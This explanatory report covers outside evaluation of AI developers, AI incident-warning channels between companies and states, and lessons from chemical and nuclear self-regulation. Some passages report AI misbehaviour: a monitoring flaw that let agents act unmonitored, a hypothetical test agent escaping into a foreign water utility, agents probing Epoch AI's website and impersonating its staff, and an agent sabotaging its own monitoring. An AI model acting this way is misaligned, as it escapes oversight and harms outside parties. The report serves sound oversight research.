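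At least one earlier evaluation fell short of that standard. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

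In September more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings. Some later terms come closer to this. The terms Anthropic announced in October bar it from vetoing METR's reports and let it redact only a few categories of information defined in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. At OpenAI, Apollo can reject a redaction made simply because a finding is unfavourable, and it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These disclosures let readers give a conclusion less weight when they know evidence is missing.

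METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report from inside Anthropic, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could redact any non-public information from this report, a much wider right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, although the two rights may belong to different agreements.

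METR used its right to describe the gaps by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The conflict between secrecy and disclosure is especially strong on this subject, because a method that lets AI speed up AI research is valuable to competitors, and outsiders need to know about it to judge how quickly dangerous abilities might arrive.

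### Talking to employees

An evaluator can read every document a company provides and still miss a problem its staff know about. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to staff on an approved list, though it can ask the company to add more people. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

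Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The agreement calls this confirmation "attestation", which is unrelated to the attestation of computer chips. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also prevents an employee outside the list from raising a concern with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI finding out.

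Some OpenAI staff already had reason to be cautious about talking to outside evaluators. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees the week before. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this description and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

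Both accounts could be true if the employees gave evaluators information that company policy told them to withhold. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who see colleagues lose their jobs in such a dispute are likely to tell evaluators less. Clear permission to share information would help. According to Infobae, Anthropic lets its employees tell METR whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories.

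### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture seems to conflict with this, because Anthropic pays for the work directly and Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic has said publicly that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool.

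Goodfire may also not be fully independent, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests its owners value their independence.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it does get free use of the companies' models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its own people have close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who founded the British consultancy Adelard, points out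 that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

A deeper problem is that the companies choose their own evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue might start approving everything to keep their favour. Fathom wants governments to license evaluators. California has passed two laws in this direction, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors. Licensing could exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators, but as long as developers choose among the licensed ones, they can still pick the most lenient.

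### Small teams and short deadlines

Evaluators have much more money than they used to. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Freedman estimates that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

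Evaluators outside the companies often have very little time as well. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but that it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Embedding should ease this problem, because embedded evaluators can follow a model through training instead of waiting for the days before its release.

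But embedded evaluators have far more to read. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Suzu Labs sells security services, so Krell has some interest in larger audits, but the Hugging Face investigators had trouble keeping up with the records of a single incident.

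Small teams can still find serious faults. The two researchers who examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. One such discovery is enough to disprove a claim that the monitoring is reliable. Finding nothing would have been much weaker evidence that the system was sound, because the researchers could examine only part of it.

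An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in the first, and probed METR's public systems in the second. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Better security would make developers more willing to share, but it would take money and staff that could otherwise go into evaluations.

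### The White House Accord

Evaluators can report a fault, but none of the terms described so far requires a company to fix it. After the summer review of its monitoring system, OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their summary.

President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed it. The one-page text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and gives boards of directors some responsibility for oversight. The signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord does not specify what an auditor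 may see or publish. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. Reuters reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| What the companies said they would do | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
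| Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

All four were promises when the White House announced these dates. Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further on outside evaluation. METR was working inside Anthropic and had published its first assessment there. OpenAI had signed its four agreements, although Apollo's four months of work would run past both deadlines. A company could meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor then saw very little.

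## Warning one another of incidents and disclosing practices

Outside evaluators usually take weeks or months to publish their findings. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, the people affected need to know within hours. Companies and governments have therefore begun to set up incident channels, which are agreed ways to promptly warn one another of a serious AI failure or misuse. They also tell one another, or the public, how they test and supervise their models, which is slower but may prevent some incidents.

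The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a particular event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | Usually a company tells an authority | Depends on the incident |
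| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

A channel between rival states doesn't fit neatly into any of these. One state warns the other after a particular event, but the recipient has no authority over the sender and may suspect the sender of an attack.

### From trigger to response

The parties first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose AI companies record 1,000 unusual events a year, of which 10 are serious. If the definition covers all 1,000, only one warning in 100 concerns something serious, and officials may overlook it. A narrower definition might produce 20 warnings, 8 of them about serious incidents, but leave the other two serious incidents unreported. The Frontier Model Forum favours narrow definitions tied to specific harms, and would leave near misses to voluntary information sharing. Its members have an interest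 in a narrow definition because they would have to file the reports, but too many warnings would still be a problem.

Someone then has to decide whether an event meets the definition. The company's engineers often learn of the event first, but they may not realise how sensitive the other computers are, and only a government can use a channel between states. Each extra approval delays the warning, so governments can save time by naming duty officers in advance and letting them send a first warning without waiting for ministers.

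Developers also have to send the warning before anyone fully understands the incident. The Forum cautions that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if it requires a company to explain a cause it may not have found yet. One solution is to send two messages. The first, within hours, would give only what the sender knows: which system is involved, when the incident began, what it has affected, whether it has stopped and whom to call. The second, days or weeks later, would explain the cause and correct any mistakes in the first.

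A company that sends a warning may be admitting that it broke the law, and it gives competitors and customers a reason to think badly of it. The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits, or triggers a separate duty to report to a regulator. But complete immunity would let a careless company escape the consequences of an accident by reporting it. The parties could instead agree not to use the warning itself against the sender, but still let investigators use evidence they find elsewhere.

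Besides a telephone line, the receiver needs people who can act on a warning, for example by disconnecting the affected computers and saving their records. It should also confirm that the warning has arrived and tell the sender what it can observe.

### A stray agent in another country

Suppose an American company is testing how well an agent can hack. A mistake in the test's setup lets the agent reach the internet, and it enters the computers of a water utility in China. Four hours later, the company's engineers notice the traffic, stop the agent and save its records. They call an American official, who warns the Chinese government two hours later.

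Chinese officials now have to decide whether the incident was an accident or a US attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out in November 2026 that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

A warning given before the victim discovers the intrusion is some evidence that the intrusion was accidental. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to volunteer a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, because a warning helps the victim repair the damage. A warning then lowers their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent. If they had discovered the intrusion first and asked about it, Washington would have denied an attack in either case, so they could have learned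 almost nothing from the denial.

They can also check parts of the message:

| What the American side tells them | How the Chinese side can check it |
|---|---|
| The intrusion began at a certain time, from certain internet addresses | Compare this with the utility's own records |
| The agent created two accounts and copied one file | Look for the accounts and for traces of the copying |
| The company has stopped the agent | See whether the traffic ends and stays away |
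| Nobody told the agent to enter the utility | Impossible from China; this requires the company's records |

The second statement is especially persuasive if the Chinese side had not found the accounts, because revealing them gives up a way back in that a real attacker would want to keep.

The last statement matters most and is the hardest to verify. The company could send the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, with details of its hacking methods removed. A hash of those records in the first warning would show that nobody had changed them since, but not that they were genuine. Chinese officials might believe a neutral examiner who had read the originals and interviewed the engineers, but the two governments would need to choose that person before the incident, while they were still on reasonable terms.

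Even then, a government could disguise a real operation as an accident. The excuse becomes less believable with each use, especially if the stray agents keep turning up in militarily useful places. The receiver also takes a risk, because confirming what it detected reveals how well it can detect intruders. Both sides will therefore probably withhold some information, so a realistic goal for a channel is to prevent a hasty response and leave full proof of innocence for later.

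### The American and Chinese channel

Late on 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They would also hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

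Both governments announced the channel and the dialogue in similar terms, but they disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI" in its statement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording, but that it did not confirm Xi had adopted the term.

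The difference matters little while the White House uses the two terms interchangeably. It could cause trouble later, because many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans. An incident involving an ordinary model might then count under the Chinese wording but not the American one. Speaking to AFP before the leaders met again, the financier Stephen Wu raised a more immediate problem. He asked who would staff each end of the line and whether the text defined an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

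A channel also fails if one side refuses to answer, as the Chinese military did over the balloon in 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages about minor events would help, because officials would learn whom to call and what a normal message looks like.

Earlier in November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the American side expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. Such an exchange would resemble the American and Russian talks on warhead safety in the 1990s, in which each side described its methods without letting the other inspect its weapons. Each government could learn something useful about testing, but neither could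 confirm that the other's companies used the methods described.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Afterwards China called the talks constructive and said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough.

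Bessent gave a more specific account in a CNBC interview the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says he described an agreement between the leaders that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. This is a promise about how each side will use AI, so it is closer to a limit than to an exchange of information. Bessent did not say how either side would check it, and satellites that can detect a missile launch can't show whether an officer or a program chose the target.

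BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't explain what these are. It also reports that Trump said they discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the accounts from Reuters and The Straits Times don't mention the guardrails. The phrase may refer to the understanding on military decisions.

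The Shenzhen meeting produced goodwill and, according to Bessent, a principle about military AI. None of these reports describes an agreed definition of an incident, a deadline for warnings, named contacts or an actual exchange of testing methods. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve such talks. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

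### What governments don't know

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows about. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Spanish version of a Project Syndicate article, that neither American nor Chinese AI companies currently give their governments the information a safety channel would need.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, though some states have passed their own laws. The White House Accord does not require companies to notify regulators. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report AI-related intrusions and other incidents, but it isn't a regulator and can't compel anyone to use them.

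The American government also has limited means of finding out for itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, while the British AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, compared with one from British developers.

China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad authority over technology companies and has recently demanded safety tests and precautions against loss of control. But it divides supervision among several bodies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes that can't require a company to open its models or internal records. Lee and Hedlin would like China to coordinate these bodies better and the United States to make testing compulsory, with an industry body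 or government agency choosing and paying the auditors.

Their argument is strongest for incidents that stay inside a company, such as an agent sabotaging its own monitoring. When an agent attacks someone else, the victim may notice and report it. Epoch AI, a research group, did so in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), which describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety evaluation. Governments can also learn of attacks from intelligence agencies and, sometimes, from companies that call them voluntarily.

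These sources are a poor basis for a fast channel between states. A victim can describe what happened to its computers but usually can't tell who ran the agent or what instructions it had. In the case of the Chinese water utility, the American government could offer a credible explanation only if the company told it promptly and handed over the records. A legal duty to report would make this more likely. Such a duty need not restrict what the company builds, so states could impose it at home and still keep the exchange between them free of binding limits.

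### Sharing among companies

Companies can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta also belong to it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

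- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone develop biological weapons or by letting a model act without supervision

Members may use what they learn only for nine safety and security purposes, including evaluating models, improving safeguards and detecting attacks. Another is making training data that corrects known safety gaps, so some shared material can end up in a competitor's model. Members have to trust one another not to use shared material for general improvements to their models.

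The agreement permits sharing, but the Forum's descriptions of it mention no duty to warn. A member whose agent escapes could therefore choose whether to tell the others. Only the six members take part, which leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used shared information to develop advice and test data on questions that could help both legitimate researchers and attackers. In May it added that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no numbers and named no company that had fixed a fault because of a warning, so outsiders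 can't check the claim. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and resulting repairs without describing them.

The best-documented use concerns the copying of models by distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to share signs that Chinese competitors were distilling their models in violation of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Distillation is partly a safety concern because the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also costs American companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with US officials' estimates.

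Rivals thus seem willing to share information when an outsider threatens all of them. Reporting their own failures is much harder, because it could embarrass them and help competitors win customers. There is little published evidence that members do so.

The law may also discourage companies from warning one another. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a US House of Representatives subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share. Meserole also asked when the government might have to publish sensitive information that a company had given it voluntarily. A company that fears publication may avoid putting its warnings in writing.

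### The Paris Call

Some governments want a wider arrangement. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and consider a new United Nations institution for standards and verification. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

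On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, mostly by video, and published a declaration of his own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the original signatories:

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
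| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Other organisations | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the commitments. The signatories promised to develop a common way to evaluate advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to describe their models' known abilities, limitations and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down.

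The signatories promised to strengthen early alerts and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could partly fill the gap that Lee and Hedlin describe, because employees can tell a government about an incident their company concealed.

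The promise to study a mechanism is weaker than the American and Chinese agreement to establish one, although neither announcement explains how warnings would work. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. That is true of any voluntary pledge. Parties can still keep a promise that carries no penalties, but the missing timetable matters more here because nobody can say when a promise without a date has been broken.

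The absence of major governments and companies further weakens the Paris Call. BetaKit points out that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the original signatories. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese system, the Paris Call would give the two governments no channel for warning each other. It could still help the signatories agree on a standard form for incident reports, which other countries might later copy, and it remains open to new signatories.

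### The Hiroshima Process reports

An older scheme relies on regular public reports. The Group of Seven started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that October. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a questionnaire on how developers apply the code. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the OECD published their answers online.

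The questions cover seven areas, including how a developer identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and helps people recognise AI-generated content. Developers write their own answers and the OECD does not audit them, but readers can check some of them. For example, anyone can look for the system cards a developer says it publishes and read what they contain, or make an image to see whether it carries the AI-generated mark the developer reports using.

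Readers can't check most statements about a developer's internal practice. A developer may write that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and refers serious incidents to senior managers, but a reader can't tell whether it skipped a test before a hurried release or whether the managers did anything. Embedded evaluators could check such statements, but only if their agreements gave them access to the right records and staff.

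The reports still provide some transparency. Because everyone answers the same questions, a vague answer stands out next to a detailed one. An employee who knows that an answer is false also has a specific public statement to challenge. But the reports are weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a plausible description of good practice is easy to write.

The Forum's members exchange specific technical details in private, while the Hiroshima reports give the public general descriptions. The OECD could make the reports easier to check without asking for dangerous details. It could ask how many serious incidents a developer had in the past year, when each began, when the developer noticed and when it warned the people affected. A developer could still leave out an incident nobody else knew about, but victims such as Epoch AI could compare the reported dates with their own records.

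## Voluntary inspection and peer review in other industries

Chemical companies and nuclear utilities let others check their work long before AI developers did. Chemical plants hosted practice inspections for a treaty that governments were still negotiating, American nuclear utilities reviewed one another's plants, and American chemical companies adopted a voluntary environmental programme. Companies in all three cases feared for their industry's reputation, but they accepted very different kinds of checks.

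### Practice inspections at chemical plants

Civilian chemical plants can make weapons with ordinary equipment. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, turns into mustard agent in a single step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Diplomats negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons in Geneva therefore wanted inspectors to visit commercial plants, which earlier arms control treaties had mostly left alone. Companies worried that inspectors from competing countries would take home their trade secrets.

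Several governments held trial inspections at home before they agreed on the rules for a chemical weapons ban. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had recently held mock inspections, partly to get companies used to official visitors. West Germany told the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the body negotiating the treaty, about a trial that February at a plant making a chemical on the draft control list. Egypt and France also reported trials to the Conference, as did New Zealand and Australia in the early 1990s.

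The trials tested ways for inspectors to rule out weapons without seeing everything. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment or restrict entry to some areas, but must try to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes four British trials at military sites, in which inspectors had access to randomly selected places. Britain concluded that this could work even where a state stored nuclear weapons. East Germany proposed starting with the least intrusive checks and going further only if doubts remained, and the United States tried this in two trials.

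Negotiators also drafted rules for handling what inspectors learned. One draft sorted information into four levels, from public facts to facts that inspectors could not take out of the plant. Inspectors would sign personal secrecy agreements that still applied after they left the job. Greco warned that secrecy could go too far. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had leaked very little, but it faced growing calls to tell the public more.

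Several trial reports found that inspectors and hosts solved secrecy problems fastest when they cooperated. The trials are weaker evidence about inspections between rivals, because most governments were inspecting plants in their own country. Challenge inspections, in which one state demands access to a suspected site in another, remained contentious. Cooper, a British adviser at the talks, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that negotiators had first imagined them as dramatic last resorts. In late 1991 some developing countries still opposed making them compulsory, and American officials also had doubts.

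Companies had more influence over routine inspections. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, had supported a ban since 1978 because its members no longer made chemical weapons, it wanted to help shape the treaty, and opposing a ban would have badly hurt its public image. In September 1989, companies with about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity sent representatives to meet the negotiators at a conference in Canberra. Trade associations then met them regularly in Geneva.

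The Office of Technology Assessment says these meetings led to several provisions that protect trade secrets. For example, a plant making the more sensitive dual-use chemicals can be inspected no more than twice a year. It gets two days' notice of a routine inspection, which lasts up to four days. Companies may cover sensitive equipment, and governments can negotiate the terms of access to particular plants.

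In June 1991 the associations even asked for wider inspections, with random visits to any plant capable of making chemical weapons. This would have spread the burden beyond the mostly Western companies that made the listed chemicals. The negotiators adopted only part of the proposal. The US government liked the idea at first, but then worried about exposing its own military sites.

The effect of the trials is difficult to separate from the effects of the industry's lobbying, the end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran. But the trials gave negotiators tested methods to write into the treaty, which opened for signature in January 1993. They also gave companies a way to find out which secrets an inspector might see. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended more mock inspections at commercial plants for this purpose.

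The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections, by contrast, and governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001 over a protocol to add them. American drug and biotechnology companies opposed routine visits, and in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would endanger national security and confidential business information. The companies' opposition may not have been decisive, because the American government also doubted that inspections would catch cheats. Biological weapons are easier to hide than chemical ones, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria.

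### Peer review of American nuclear plants

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It works alongside the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and aims for higher standards than the law requires.

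INPO sends teams to examine each plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, found that the teams visited about once every 17 months. INPO now also monitors plants continuously. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry. Utilities pay for its work, and their chief executives sit on its board.

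INPO has no legal power over its members, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. It grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the chief executives of other utilities see the grades, though the public doesn't. Slides by Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, also list tough language, follow-up actions and insurance rates as ways to hold a plant to account. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

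Utilities have a further financial reason to care about one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if one plant has a serious accident, the owners of other reactors may have to pay extra premiums towards the damages. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO's inspectors than of the NRC's, argues that the Three Mile Island accident made utilities realise they were insuring one another. He says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

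The regulator can act when this pressure fails. Under rules from 1990, NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that utilities had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in them. The inspectors could not keep copies of the reports or base penalties on them. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one case, the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown.

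Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, considered INPO a surprising success. Camacho cites modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998, which linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. He also notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence because serious accidents are rare. Suppose the industry would otherwise have had one every 25 years on average. It would still have had about a 15 per cent chance of avoiding one for 47 years:

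e^(−47/25) ≈ 0.15

The NRC, equipment makers and the utilities themselves also worked on safety throughout this period. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to measure because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, leaving no comparison group.

Confidentiality encourages plants to be frank, but it also keeps safety information from the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so this was a small share, but GAO recommended publishing them all. An anti-nuclear group founded by the campaigner Ralph Nader later obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports the group's claim that the NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half of the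 shortcomings INPO had identified.

The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, wanted a similar body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, that the industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight.

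The commission also showed how a company can judge its safety by the wrong measures. BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that BP had paid attention to workers' injuries and neglected the conditions that cause explosions.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair the damage. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take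 part. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme.

The American programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but didn't set target results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste but could choose how much, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have counted. Each company assessed itself every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside had to check it. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

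King and Lenox published their study of the results in 2000. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database of emissions that American manufacturers have to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. American law sets a "reportable quantity" for each toxic chemical, the size of an accidental release that requires emergency action. A plant's total emissions, E, were:

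E = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

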